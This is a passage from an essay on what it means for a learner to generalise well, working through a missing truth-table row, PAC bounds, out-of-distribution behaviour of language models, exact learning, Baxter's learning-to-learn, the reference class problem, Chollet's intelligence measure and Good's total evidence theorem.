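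This still leaves open why the smooth part should be right. Many functions fit the data perfectly, and the training procedure picks one of them. A common answer is that the procedure favours simple functions, where "simple" may mean smooth, having small weights, or having a short description. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that the theorems connect low risk to the simplicity of a *class* of functions, not of an individual function. They know of no theorem that connects the simplicity of an individual function to low risk in a comparable way, though they don't claim to have surveyed every result. Some bounds for individual networks are informative, but only when the functions that fit the data are compressible under a prior chosen beforehand, which is an assumption about the learning problem. The objection still holds for the truth table, where calling OR or XOR simpler doesn't by itself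 give a reason to expect that function.

### An input that hardly ever comes up

Spikes are harmless because almost no inputs fall on them. The same arithmetic can hide an error that matters.

Suppose that the input 11 has a probability of 0.1% and the other three rows share the rest equally. In 1,000 i.i.d. draws, the probability that 11 never appears is

0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37

In more than a third of samples, then, the learner faces the original puzzle, with three rows seen and one missing. If it guesses wrong on the missing row, 11, its risk is still only 0.1%. This is well within the PAC bound, which guarantees with 95% confidence that a learner that fits its 1,000 examples has a risk of at most 0.6%, even if the class contains all sixteen functions of two bits.

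If the two bits record whether each of an aircraft's two engines has failed, the answer matters most on 11, so it is a poor defence to say, as is usual, that an input too rare to appear in training will be just as rare later. Weighting the loss so that a mistake on 11 counts a thousand times as much would make the expected loss reflect that mistake. But the learner would still need an assumption or an example to get the answer right, and it takes about 3,000 draws to have a 95% chance of seeing 11 at least once.

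### Equal test loss, different behaviour

If 11 has a probability of exactly zero, no number of draws will help, and two learners that disagree about it have the same risk. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that language models are often in this situation. A language model assigns probabilities to the next word or symbol given the text so far, and its test loss measures how well those probabilities match fresh text from the training distribution. If p is the true distribution over texts and q is the model's, the excess over the lowest possible loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

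KL(p‖q) = Σₓ p(x) · ln( p(x) / q(x) )

A text with p(x) = 0 adds nothing to the sum, so the model's loss does not depend on what it does after an opening that never occurs in the training distribution.

Reizinger and colleagues trained a transformer (the type of network behind current language models) on strings made of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as aabb. Two rules define these strings: the numbers of a's and b's match, and no a follows a b. They gave the network openings that break the ordering rule, such as abaa, and checked whether it completed them with equal counts, as in abaabb. It did so in 43.7% of cases, averaged over 20 training runs, while an untrained network never did. Two further networks got an extra training signal, helpful for one and harmful for the other. All three trained networks reached the same minimal test loss, but they balanced the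 counts at widely different rates.

The experiment is small and the language artificial, but one such case is enough to show that test loss does not determine what a model does outside the training distribution. The 43.7% figure is harder to interpret. When a string has already broken one rule, there is no proof that the other still holds, so balancing the counts is the right continuation only if we assume that the rules apply separately.

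*Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* (2024) studies the same kind of test and classes it as a form of compositional generalisation, because a formal language is a composition of rules.

Real text rarely has a probability of exactly zero, so Reizinger and colleagues also consider openings that are merely very improbable. Their example is *in-context learning*, the ability to pick up a task from a few worked examples in the prompt. They start from a distribution p that provably supports this ability and construct another distribution q, as close to p as one likes in the divergence above, that gives the wrong answer after a long prompt of worked examples. To do this, they swap the two most probable answers for a few such prompts. Because long prompts of this form are so improbable, the swap barely changes the divergence. They prove that such a q exists, but not that training would find it,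 and they need a new q for each length of prompt. Still, the result means that low test loss alone cannot explain in-context learning.

Two networks that give the same output on every input can still differ in accuracy after further training. Reizinger and colleagues cite an experiment in which Liu and colleagues embedded a small transformer in a larger one without changing the function it computed. Training the larger network led to a different solution with the same loss, and after further training on new tasks the accuracies differed by 10%.

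### Demanding the right answer on every input

One response to all this is to stop averaging. György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Statistical Learning*, propose that systems meant to reason deductively should aim at *exact learning*, a criterion that the computer scientist Dana Angluin introduced in the 1980s. When each input has one right output, it asks the learner to minimise

max_x [h(x) ≠ f(x)]

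which is 0 if h is right about every input and 1 if it is wrong about even one. This amounts to requiring zero risk under every input distribution, because a distribution may put all of its probability on a single input where h fails. The labels stay fixed, and only the frequencies of the inputs vary.

A general-purpose system has no known distribution of future inputs, so its developers train it, find a benchmark on which it does badly, add data and train again. György and colleagues read this cycle as a sign that developers really want the system to be correct on every input. Moreover, one wrong step in a deduction can spoil the conclusion, and a rule such as addition has a right answer for every well-formed input. They list many failures of language models on simple problems. Some of these come from older models such as GPT-4, and they grant that newer models often fix the reported problems,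 but they doubt that the fixes address the underlying weakness.

The mathematical part of the argument applies to any model. If two possible targets differ only on a rare set of inputs, a learner that has seen none of those inputs cannot tell them apart. Let p be the smallest probability with which any two functions in the class disagree. With fewer than 1/(2p) examples, every learner has at least one target in the class that it fails to identify with a probability of at least 1/4. In the truth table where 11 has a probability of 0.1%, OR and XOR disagree only on 11, so the threshold is 500 examples.

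Identifying a target exactly can take a very large number of random examples, even when the inputs are spread evenly. For example, suppose two targets each compare a pair of m-bit numbers. One returns 1 if the left number is greater than or equal to the right number, and the other returns 1 only if it is strictly greater. Both are linear classifiers, which add up weighted bits and check the total against a threshold, and both return 0 and 1 about equally often. They disagree only when the two numbers are equal, which happens with probability 2^(−m) if all inputs are equally likely. For 32-bit numbers this is about one in four billion, so reliably telling the targets apart takes more than two billion random examples. Confusing them barely increases the risk. Every input has the same positive probability in training, so none of them is out of distribution.

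A learner could get round this by preferring ≥, but many learners can't have such a preference because of symmetries in how they respond to changes in the data. Suppose a learner flips its predictions whenever all the training labels are flipped, and is unaffected by the order of the input bits. Flipping the labels turns ≥ into <, and swapping the two numbers then turns < into >. The learner must therefore treat ≥ and > the same way, and it needs the data to decide between them. György and colleagues show that this applies to standard multilayer networks trained by gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the loss.

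### When can a learner be exactly right?

Exact learning is hopeless where only data define the right answer, as György and colleagues accept for image and speech recognition. Where a rule defines it, the difficulty depends largely on which targets are possible. Suppose we know the target is the XOR of some subset of 40 bits. Any two different functions of this kind disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so a candidate from this class with a risk below 1/2 under the uniform distribution must be exactly right. Fifty random examples are enough to identify the target with a probability above 99.9%, although there are about a trillion possible inputs. Exact learning is easy here because no function in the class is only slightly wrong, but this assumes that the target belongs to the class.

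A teacher who knows the target rule can also choose the examples. György and colleagues prove that for any linear classifier on d bits, some set of at most 2d + 2 examples is enough for a maximum-margin learner to learn it exactly. This learner picks the dividing boundary that lies farthest from the examples on either side. For two 32-bit numbers, that means at most 130 examples instead of billions. The set has to suit the learner as well as the target, and György and colleagues expect the same examples to teach a multilayer network very little.

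In Angluin's original setting, the learner can ask for the output on an input of its choice, or propose a rule and receive a counterexample if the rule is wrong. Asking for the output on 11 would complete the truth table, but 11 would then no longer be an unseen input. On larger problems, the value of questions depends on how much the learner can infer about the remaining inputs from a few answers.

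Another approach is to change what the learner has to learn. György and colleagues trained a transformer on small logic problems, each with some facts, some if-then rules and a query. Other researchers had earlier found that a network trained on problems from one random generator scored almost perfectly on new problems from that generator but failed to generalise to problems from a second, although both generators covered the same space of problems. When the training data also spelled out the reasoning step by step, György and colleagues' transformer solved every test problem from its own generator and 99.9% of those from the other, a large improvement that still falls short of the exact standard.

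The last result also shows that, under this standard, a learner wrong about one input in a billion gets the same score, 1, as a learner wrong about all of them. Exactness is hard to check too, because confirming that a network compares 32-bit numbers correctly by trying every input would take 2⁶⁴ tests, or about 18 billion billion. György and colleagues reply that exactness can be worth aiming at even where nobody can verify it, and that as societies give AI systems more freedom to act, even an unlikely mistake may be unacceptable if it could be catastrophic. They have a good case for exactness as a goal in arithmetic or logic, but it is less useful as a measure of how well learners generalise, because it does not rank the imperfect ones.

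### What counts as a different distribution?

Researchers can also test a learner on data from some other distribution, which is a middle course between considering only the training distribution and considering every possible one. They call such data *out-of-distribution*. Farquhar and Gal warn in *What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not* that the term is ambiguous, and that people may believe their progress is general when it holds only in limited cases. They criticise the standard definition, which counts data as out-of-distribution if they come from a distribution other than the training one.

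The truth table shows how little that definition specifies. If the probability of 11 rises from 0.1% to 0.2%, the distribution is different, though hardly anyone would call this a new situation. A rise to 25% increases the risk of a learner that confuses OR with XOR from 0.1% to 25%, though no new inputs have become possible. One also cannot tell from the input 11 alone which of these distributions it came from.

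Farquhar and Gal distinguish four types instead: transformed, related, complement and synthetic distributions. For a network trained on photographs of cats and dogs, blurred versions of those photographs come from a transformed distribution, and photographs of cats and dogs from another country come from a related one. Photographs of aeroplanes belong to the complement, since they lie outside what the network was trained to recognise, and images made by a computer program are synthetic. Good performance on one of these types is weak evidence about the others. The network could still label a blurred cat correctly, but no label it can give is right for an aeroplane, so the best we can hope for is that it signals that something is wrong.

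Such a signal is hard to get from the network itself. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) write in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that many detection methods rely on a classifier's uncertainty or learned features, but a classifier trained only to separate cats from dogs may be confidently wrong about something else. The detectors are also hard to test. *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out of Distribution Detection* (2023) points out that the set of possible inputs outside the training distribution is infinite, so every test uses some stand-in for it. *Expecting The Unexpected* (2023) notes that for some shifts the correct classification is undefined even though the labels are familiar, in which case there is no error rate to measure.

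Unseen inputs also vary in how novel they are. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) tests language models on operations that change strings of letters. One operation moves each letter thirteen places along the alphabet, turning APPL into NCCY, and another moves the first letter to the end, turning NCCY into CCYN. A test case counts as partially out of distribution if some of its operations appeared in training but the whole combination did not, and as fully out of distribution if none of them appeared. In the experiment with a's and b's, the opening abaa had zero probability in training, but both of its letters were familiar and one of the two rules could still be followed.

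A forum post, *the true test dataset for a generalised task*, proposes testing a learner on data from a different distribution. An ordinary test set can show that a learner has overfitted its sample, but it takes a test set from a different distribution to show that the learner has overfitted the distribution and missed the task. The post warns that such a test set is good for little more than a single use, because anyone who keeps adjusting a learner to do well on it will end up overfitting that distribution too. The proposal also assumes that the task exists apart from the distribution. This is true of addition, since every pair of numbers has a sum even if it is rarely asked for, but it may not be true when the learner is given only three rows of a truth table and nothing else defines the task.

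## Success on the problems that come up in practice

Kaarel's first proposal was that a learner generalises well if it does well on problems like the given one that come up in practice. In practice, three rows of a truth table usually appear in some context, such as a chapter on adding binary numbers or the manual for a burglar alarm, and these two contexts tend to contain different functions. To apply the proposal, we have to average over whole problems, not just over the inputs within one problem.

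### Averaging over problems

Let a *problem* consist of a target function f, the training examples S and a source s, which covers who set the problem and how they chose the examples. A *task distribution* Q gives each such problem a probability. If h stands for the learner's predictions once it has S and s, the criterion asks for a low value of

Σ Q(f, S, s) · error(h, f)

where the sum runs over all problems and error(h, f) is the off-training-set error. Wolpert's sum had the same form, but its weights w(f) were left open. Here the weight of f is P(f | S, s), which is how often f turns out to be the target among problems with these examples and this source.

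This also determines the best learner. For each unseen input, it adds up the probabilities of the functions that give 0 and of those that give 1, and predicts the output with the larger total. This prediction can differ from the output of the most probable function. If one function with probability 0.4 gives 0, and two others with probability 0.3 each give 1, the best prediction is 1. No learner with the same information can have a lower average error, because the probability that a prediction is wrong is the total probability of the functions that give the other output.

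Bayes' rule splits the weight into two factors:

P(f | S, s) ∝ P(f | s) · P(S | f, s)

Knowing the source of the problems can help a learner judge both how often problems from this source have the target f and how likely the source would be to produce these particular examples if f were the target.

### An adder or an alarm

For the missing-row example, suppose that 30% of problems are adder exercises and 70% are alarm exercises. Adder exercises usually ask for the last binary digit of the sum of two bits, which is their XOR, because 1 + 1 is 10 in binary. Alarm exercises ask whether an alarm with two sensors should ring, and the usual answer is OR. Suppose also that the target is XOR in 90% of the adder exercises and 5% of the alarm exercises, and OR in all the others. Every exercise gives the rows 00, 01 and 10 and leaves out 11, so the examples fit both functions equally well, and only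 the first factor matters.

A learner told the source should answer 0 for adder exercises, where it errs 10% of the time, and 1 for alarm exercises, where it errs 5% of the time. Its overall error is

0.30 × 0.10 + 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.065

or 6.5%. This learner gets about one exercise in fifteen wrong, but by this standard it generalises as well as anything could with the information it has. Exact learning would have called it a failure.

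The criterion also separates the two learners that tied when OR and XOR counted equally. The nearest-neighbour learner always answers 1 and errs on 30.5% of these problems, while the learner that assumes the XOR of some subset of the bits always answers 0 and errs on 69.5%. Neither uses the source, so even the better one has an error rate far above 6.5%.

### Learning the mix from earlier problems

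I made up the percentages, but a real learner would have to find them out. Baxter (2011), in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, describes how it could do so from earlier problems, developing ideas that he had been publishing since 1995. In Baxter's model, the learner lives in an *environment* of related problems, with a distribution Q that controls which ones it is likely to meet. It also has several classes of functions to choose from, and wants the class that suits the environment best. With finitely many possible problems T, the error of a class F is

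er(F) = Σ_T Q(T) · min_{h in F} risk_T(h)

that is, the risk of the best function in the class on each problem, averaged over problems.

Two of the classes that gave opposite answers for the missing row are the six functions whose output never drops when an input bit rises and the four that take the XOR of some subset of the bits. The first class contains OR, and its best function for XOR gets one row in four wrong. The second contains XOR, and its best function for OR also gets one row in four wrong. XOR is the target in 30.5% of our exercises and OR in the rest, so if all four inputs are equally likely, the first class has an error of 0.305/4, or about 7.6%, and the second 0.695/4, or about 17.4%. The learner should therefore pick the first class. It can make this choice without knowing these figures by counting which function comes up more often in past exercises with all four rows filled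 in. By Hoeffding's inequality, 40 exercises are enough to pick the right class with 95% confidence.

Baxter's general theorem covers far richer families of classes, but its guarantee requires many more problems. To estimate the error of every class to within ten percentage points with 95% confidence, it requires at least 130,000 problems, however simple the family. That many are sufficient for the guarantee, but far fewer may be enough in practice. Baxter also shows that learning several problems together can reduce the number of examples needed for each. For neural networks that use the same features on every problem, the number of examples needed per problem is at most on the order of a + b/n, where n is the number of problems, a is the number needed if the right features are already known, and b measures how complex the possible features are.

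A learner can also get its notion of similarity from an environment. Baxter reports an experiment in which a distance measure trained on 400 Japanese characters worked unchanged for learning 2,600 new characters. Earlier, two ways of describing pairs of bits ("how many bits differ" and "matching or mixed") led to opposite answers for 11. The three rows were not enough to show which description was better, but a stock of solved problems from the same environment might be.

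Two weaknesses of the i.i.d. standard also apply at the level of problems. First, a low average can hide bad cases. If er(F) is 1%, up to a tenth of the problems could still have a best achievable error of 10%. Second, the guarantee holds only if new problems come from the same Q as the old ones. *Theoretical Models of Learning to Learn* (Baxter, 2020) also gives a Bayesian version, with the same central assumption of an environment of related problems.

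### How someone chose the examples

In the adder and alarm exercises, the source mattered because it made some targets more likely. The source can also matter because of how the examples were chosen, even when the examples are the same.

Suppose a learner knows that 10, 30 and 60 belong to a set that is either "multiples of ten up to 100", which has 10 members, or "even numbers up to 100", which has 50. If the three numbers were drawn at random with replacement, the probability of getting them in that order is (1/10)³ for the multiples of ten and (1/50)³ for the even numbers. The examples are therefore 5³, or 125, times as probable if the set is the multiples of ten, since it would be quite a coincidence to draw three multiples of ten from the even numbers.

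Now suppose someone drew 10, 30 and 60 from a hat containing the numbers from 1 to 100, asked whether each belonged to the set, and heard "yes" three times. Both sets contain these three numbers, and the draw didn't depend on which set was right, so the ratio is 1 to 1 and the examples don't help to choose between them.

The difference affects predictions. A learner might start out thinking the even numbers are ten times as probable as the multiples of ten. After seeing three multiples of ten drawn at random from the set, it should give 44 only a 7% chance of belonging, but if they were drawn from the hat, it should still give 44 a 91% chance.

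Xu and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, call the rule behind the first case the *size principle*. If a set has K members, n random draws from it have probability (1/K)ⁿ, so smaller sets gain on larger ones with every example that fits both. But a learner that began with equal odds on every possible set would always settle on the set containing only the examples it had seen. The set containing only 10, 30 and 60, for instance, is favoured over the multiples of ten by about 37 to 1. Xu and Tenenbaum point out that the learner generalises only if it starts with most of its belief on relatively few sets.

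The first experiment tested whether people reason this way about words. Twenty-two students helped a puppet that spoke a foreign language to pick out the objects it wanted. They saw either one or three photographs labelled with a new word, such as "fep", and chose the other feps from 24 other photographs of animals, vegetables and vehicles. If the example was a Dalmatian, the 24 included two more Dalmatians, two other dogs and four other animals. The table gives averages across the three kinds of object.

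| Examples shown | Same narrow kind chosen (other Dalmatians) | Same middle kind chosen (other dogs) | Same broad kind chosen (other animals) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One (a Dalmatian) | 96% | 76% | 9% |
| Three of a narrow kind (three Dalmatians) | 95% | 16% | 1% |

When the examples were three different dogs, the students chose 91% of the objects at the middle level and 4% of those at the broad level. When the examples were three different animals, they chose 87% of the objects at the broad level.

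The drop from 76% to 16% is important because three Dalmatians rule out no meaning that one Dalmatian left open. A learner that only crosses out refuted meanings therefore has no reason to narrow its guess. A learner that counts associations has no reason to either, since the word has gone with both dogs and Dalmatians every time. The size principle predicts the drop. Xu and Tenenbaum also tested three- and four-year-olds, using toys instead of photographs, and report that the children narrowed their guesses in the same way.

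But the examples in this experiment were always chosen the same way. Seeing three nearly identical pictures side by side might make people guess narrowly for some other reason, such as by drawing their attention to the spots. A better test is to keep the examples the same and change who picks them, which Xu and Tenenbaum did in a second study, *Sensitivity to Sampling in Bayesian Word Learning*. As the online chapter *Sampling assumptions* describes, children and adults saw three blue circles with lines in them, all with the same new name. In one condition, a teacher who knew the word picked all three. In the other, the teacher picked one and the learner picked the rest. People were much more likely to restrict the word to blue circles when the teacher picked all three.

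The number example shows why this is reasonable. If a teacher draws 10 from the set at random, and the learner then asks about 30 and 60, only the 10 counts as a random draw, so the odds for the multiples of ten are 5 to 1 instead of the 125 to 1 that three random draws would give.

The same could happen with the missing row. If people who set XOR exercises held back the row for input 11 half the time, as a test, and people who set OR exercises did so a quarter of the time, its absence would double the odds of XOR over OR without any change to the three visible rows.

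### Which problems are like this one?

So far, "problems like the given one" has meant adder exercises or alarm exercises. But an exercise also belongs to many other classes, such as those by the same author, those printed in the same year, or those with exactly one row missing, and XOR may be more common in some of these classes than in others.

Among 1,000 of our exercises, 700 are about alarms, and 35 of those have XOR as their target. Suppose that 40 of the 700 come from an electronics course, and that 24 of these 40 have XOR as their target. Given only that an exercise is about alarms, the probability that its target is XOR is 5%. Given also that it comes from the electronics course, the probability is 60%, and the best answer changes from 1 to 0. A learner that takes the course into account errs on 5.7% of all exercises, so 6.5% was the lowest possible error only under a description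 of the source that leaves out the course.

Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*. Critics usually raise it against the view that probabilities are frequencies, but Alan Hájek argues that it affects the other informative accounts of probability too. He proposes treating conditional probability as basic. On this view, "5% given that it's an alarm exercise" and "60% given that it's an alarm exercise from an electronics course" are both correct, and neither is *the* probability of XOR. Hájek concedes that this leaves open which of the two we should act on.

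If the frequencies were known, the narrowest possible class would be at least as good as any other, since extra information can't make the best learner worse. But the frequencies have to be estimated from past cases, and narrower classes have fewer of them. The narrowest class contains only this exercise, in which the frequency of XOR is either 0 or 1, and the original problem was to find out which. The practical advice is to use the narrowest class that has a decent number of recorded cases. This is sensible, but it leaves people to judge how many cases are enough, and which class to use when two narrow ones disagree and nobody has recorded cases that belong to both.

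A learner's average success across problems depends on what counts as one problem, which isn't always clear. Baxter notes that most people would treat recognising a group of faces as a single problem with many labels, while he models it as many problems, one for each face.

The word-learners faced a similar choice, since Max the Dalmatian is a Dalmatian, a dog and an animal, but they could get evidence from how a speaker used the word. The phrase "problems like this one" doesn't pick out a particular class that we could discover by asking for more examples, unless the person applying the standard already has a use in mind.

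### When the mix changes

A learner's rating can also change while the learner stays the same. If adder exercises grew to 80% of the total, the nearest-neighbour learner's error would rise from 30.5% to 73%, and the other source-blind learner's would fall from 69.5% to 27%. The second learner has the lower error once adder exercises exceed about 53% of the total. It seems odd that a textbook publisher's choice of exercises could determine whether a learner generalises well.

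By this standard, we can't say that one learner generalises better than another without saying where and when. I don't find that very damaging, because if we rate learners in order to use them, the ratings should change when the use does. Whether snow tyres are better than summer tyres also depends on the season, and we can still judge whether a tyre is good for the conditions it will be used in.

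Using the source also gives some protection against changes in the mix of adders and alarms. The learner that answers 0 for adders and 1 for alarms errs between 5% and 10% of the time whatever the mix. Changes within a source can still raise its error. If alarms that ring only when the sensors disagree became popular, and XOR's share of alarm exercises rose to 60%, its overall error would jump to 45% until it adapted.

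A harder difficulty is that we want learners to do well on the problems that will come up, but our records cover only those that already have. Whether the past mix of problems is a guide to the future mix is itself a question about unseen cases, and the criterion does not help answer it.

### Discounting what the developer supplied

The criterion counts right answers regardless of how the learner reached them. A developer who knew the two sources could write a program with one line for adders and one for alarms, and it would reach 6.5% without learning anything. Chollet (2019) objects to ratings of this kind in *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He argues that developers can use enough prior knowledge or training data to "buy" as much skill as they like, and the score then doesn't show how far the system itself can generalise.

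Chollet distinguishes *system-centric* generalisation, which is success in situations new to the system, from *developer-aware* generalisation, which is success in situations new to both the system and its developer. A given alarm exercise may be new to the two-line program, but the program's developer had seen plenty like it.

His measure of intelligence tries to subtract this help. It uses *algorithmic complexity*: H(a) is the length of the shortest program that outputs a, and H(a | b) is the length of the shortest program that produces a when it gets b as input. Let Sol be the shortest program that does a task well enough, Train the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training situations, and IS₀ the system before training. Then

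priors = [H(Sol) − H(Sol | IS₀)] / H(Sol)

generalisation difficulty = H(Sol | Train, IS₀) / H(Sol)

The priors are the share of the solution that the developer has built in. The generalisation difficulty is the share that would still be missing given both the initial system and the shortest program that fits the training situations. *Experience* is the sum of how much each training step reduces what is still missing. If a fast learner gets everything it needs from the first ten steps, Chollet doesn't count the next ninety, but he counts all hundred for a slow learner that needs them.

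Each task then contributes, roughly,

skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

and the system's intelligence is the average over a chosen range of tasks, with more weight on those that matter more. The two-line program scores badly because its developer supplied nearly the whole solution. Its priors are close to 1 and its generalisation difficulty is close to 0.

Chollet illustrates what he means by difficulty with a learner that sees two labelled points on a line, −0.75 (false) and 0.15 (true). The very short program "true if x is greater than 0" fits both. The next point, −0.1, is true. The short program gets it wrong, but a longer one that stores the old points and copies the label of the nearest gets it right, since −0.1 is closer to 0.15. If the shortest program that fits the past data also works on future data, the task has a generalisation difficulty of zero, and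 success on it earns no credit.

The formula is hard to apply to a real system because, according to Chollet, fully quantifying prior knowledge would generally be impractical. He recommends comparing only systems that start with similar priors, and he followed this advice in his own benchmark, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). In each task, the test-taker sees an average of 3.3 pairs of coloured input and output grids and must produce the output grid for a new input. The tasks are meant to require only knowledge that people have from early on, such as what an object is or how to count small numbers. Chollet kept 200 of the tasks private so that developers couldn't prepare for them.

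The measure still has the reference class problem, because someone has to choose the range of tasks and their weights. Chollet accepts this, calling the value of one range over another "entirely subjective". He chooses tasks that matter to humans because, he argues, we can't meaningfully assess any other range at present.

Whether efficiency is the right thing to measure is also debatable. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, grants that acquiring skills efficiently is one sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all people mean by the word. For generalisation, I think the right measure depends on what the rating is for. Someone who has to complete the table for an alarm tonight should take the learner with the lowest error on alarm exercises, whoever supplied its knowledge. Chollet's question is more useful than the 6.5% for judging how the same learner would cope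 with a kind of exercise that its developer never thought of.

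## Removing the information about where a problem came from

Kaarel's second proposal still judges a learner by its success on the problems that come up in practice, but the learner gets only the input-output pairs, with no information about the situations that produced the problems.

The two-line program for adders and alarms shows why the information about where a problem came from should be removed. The program gets its error down to 6.5% by reading only the heading above the table, and it would give the same answers if the table were blank. If generalising well means drawing the right conclusions from examples, this program deserves no credit. Removing the heading takes away the only information it uses.

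The criterion is the same average over real problems as before, but the learner must now predict from the training examples S alone, without the source s.

### What the best learner does without the source

The best learner still adds up the probabilities of the functions that give 0 and of those that give 1, but each function now has the weight P(f | S) instead of P(f | S, s). Every problem has exactly one source, so we can split this weight by source:

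P(f | S) = Σₛ P(s | S) · P(f | S, s)

The first factor is how probable each source is, given the examples. The second is the weight the learner would have used if it had known the source.

In the missing-row example, all the exercises show the same three rows, so the rows carry no information about the source, and P(s | S) is just the mix of exercises. With the earlier figures for adders (30% of exercises, 90% of them XOR) and alarms (70% of exercises, 5% of them XOR), this gives

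P(XOR | S) = 0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.305

The best learner therefore answers 1, as OR does, and errs 30.5% of the time. Hiding the source costs it 24 percentage points.

Hiding the source also makes the mix of sources matter more. Without the heading, the best answer is 1 if the share of adders is below the 53% mark worked out earlier, and 0 if it is above. To answer well, the learner needs to know how common each source is, which is itself information about where problems come from. This is a good reason to agree with Kaarel that the criterion isn't clean.

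Counting all sources equally doesn't help, because the best answer then depends on how we divide the exercises into sources. With adders and alarms at half each, XOR has a probability of 47.5%, and the best answer is 1. If we split the adder exercises into textbook and exam exercises, each of the three sources counts for a third. XOR then has a probability of about 62%, and the best answer is 0.

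Removing information about where each exercise came from does not guarantee that a program's score comes from using the examples. A program that always answers 1 reaches the best possible score of 30.5% without looking at the table. Its developer no longer knows the source of each exercise but may still know the mix of sources, and can build that knowledge into the program.

With more varied examples, a learner can recover some of the information the tester removed. Suppose that each sheet contains two tables from the same source, a complete one followed by one with the row for 11 missing, and that the shared source is the only connection between their targets. If the first table is XOR, the probability that the sheet is about adders is 0.27/0.305, or about 89%, and the probability that the second table is XOR is 80%. If the first table is OR, the probability that the second is XOR falls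 to 9%. The best learner copies the first table's answer and errs on only 12% of sheets. The conclusion it draws from the examples is largely about the source.

### Is it ever better to know less?

A learner that ignores a heading it can see violates what the philosopher Rudolf Carnap called the principle of total evidence, which requires using all the available evidence to work out a probability. *The requirement of total evidence* (Schurz, 2025) explains that, for a prediction about a single case, this means using the narrowest relevant reference class for which we have evidence.

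It is less obvious why anyone should follow it. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the question through several authors, including the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, who discussed it in 1931. In her example, someone draws a card from an ordinary pack and lays it face down. The probability that it is a jack, queen or king is 3/13. But if the card has a mark on its back, and only a fifth of the marked cards are jacks, queens or kings, the probability is 1/5. Each figure is correct relative to its own evidence, so we need a reason to prefer the second.

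In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good proved that if looking at some evidence does not itself reduce utility, a Bayesian who looks before deciding has an expected utility at least as high as one who decides without looking. The table shows how this works for the missing row. Each entry is the share of all exercises with that source and answer.

| | Adder exercises | Alarm exercises | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
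| 0 is right (XOR) | 0.270 | 0.035 | 0.305 |
| 1 is right (OR) | 0.030 | 0.665 | 0.695 |

A learner without the source has to choose one row for the whole table, and the better row gives 0.695. A learner with the source can choose the larger entry in each column, which gives 0.270 + 0.665 = 0.935. The second total can never be lower than the first, because no entry exceeds the largest entry in its own column. In general, if a(j, k) is the probability of evidence k times the expected utility of answer j given k,

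Σₖ maxⱼ a(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ a(j, k)

The two sides are equal only when one answer is best in every column, and then the evidence doesn't change what the learner should do.

Schurz shows that the result covers practical decisions and also predictions, whatever rule is used to score them. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extends it to uncertain evidence, such as a smudged heading. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the theorem's conclusion "clearly false" and questions its presuppositions. Schurz replies that some of the counterexamples, including Schwarz's first, depend on information that takes effort or resources to acquire. Reading one word above a table takes almost no effort, so those counterexamples have little force here.

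A more important limitation is that the expected utility depends on the learner's own probabilities, which may be wrong. A learner that mixes up the two sources will answer 1 for adders and 0 for alarms, and will err 93.5% of the time. It would do better to ignore the heading. According to Torsell, Hosiasson argued that more information never lowers a bettor's actual winnings if the bettor's probabilities match the actual frequencies. In a second argument, without this assumption, she showed only that more information never lowers the winnings the bettor expects.

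Good's theorem doesn't refute the removal criterion, though, because a test can hide information without implying that people should ignore it elsewhere. Judges at a blind wine tasting hide the labels to find out what tasters can tell from the wine, but they don't believe that people should buy wine without reading the label. Similarly, a tester can hide the heading to compare what learners infer from the rows, and still advise everyone to read headings outside the test.

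Hiding the source of a problem sometimes loses nothing relevant. Schurz considers employers who are not allowed to take an applicant's sex into account, which seems to conflict with using all the evidence. He argues that if the employer assesses the properties that directly affect job performance, these *screen off* sex, meaning that it has no further relevance once they are known. Similarly, the examples S screen off the source s when P(f | S, s) = P(f | S) for the target f. This happens, for example, when the target is known to be the XOR of some subset of 40 bits and the examples single out the subset. Three rows of a two-bit table leave both OR and XOR possible, so they can't screen off a source that makes one of them more likely. The source can therefore matter only when the examples leave the answer open, and those are the cases that made generalisation puzzling.

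### What counts as information about origin?

Deleting the heading may not remove all the information about a problem's source, because the order of the rows can also reveal it. Suppose alarm manuals list the rows in the order 00, 01, 10, while textbooks on addition list them in the order 00, 10, 01. A learner that receives the pairs as a list can then identify the source every time, and its lowest possible error is again 6.5%. The tester can prevent this by shuffling the rows, since their order has nothing to do with the target function.

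The order of the variables is harder to deal with. Swapping the two bits doesn't change OR or XOR, but it does change many other functions. If alarm manuals always put the off-switch last, a learner could use this convention on unseen alarms, and shuffling the columns would remove it. The equivalent for photographs is to apply one fixed shuffle to the pixels of every image. A learner could then no longer assume that neighbouring pixels show neighbouring parts of a scene, which helps image-recognition networks a great deal. This assumption is in a sense information about where the inputs came from, since it depends on how cameras work, but most people would call it part of the problem of recognising pictures.

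Now suppose that the tester goes further and gives every complete input a randomly chosen new name. The learner then can't distinguish between unseen inputs. Each has the same probability of having output 1, so the best learner gives the same answer for all of them. It can count how often each output has occurred, but it can't learn which sort of input goes with which output. The tester therefore has to stop removing information before this point, and where the tester stops determines which similarities the learner can use. Deciding what to erase involves the same choice as before, between describing pairs of bits by how many bits differ and describing them as "matching" or "mixed".

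The pairs also don't show who chose them, so a learner can't tell whether a teacher deliberately chose three Dalmatians or the dogs happened to walk past. The learner can still see that the row for 11 is missing, which may be evidence about the target. To remove this evidence, the tester would have to choose the missing row at random, and the problem would then no longer be the one that came up in practice.

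It is even harder to remove the information that somebody chose to pose the problem. There are 2 to the power 2⁴⁰ Boolean functions of 40 bits, and nearly all of them have no description much shorter than their full list of outputs. People rarely ask about those functions, so a learner can expect a pattern simply because someone thought the question worth asking. We could remove this information by weighting every function equally, but then all learners would have the same average accuracy on unseen inputs, by the no-free-lunch theorem.

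A defender of the criterion can reply that the learner is allowed to know what problems are like in general, just not where this one came from. This distinction is sensible, but it means removing only some of the information, and someone has to decide how much.

### Chest X-rays that reveal their hospital

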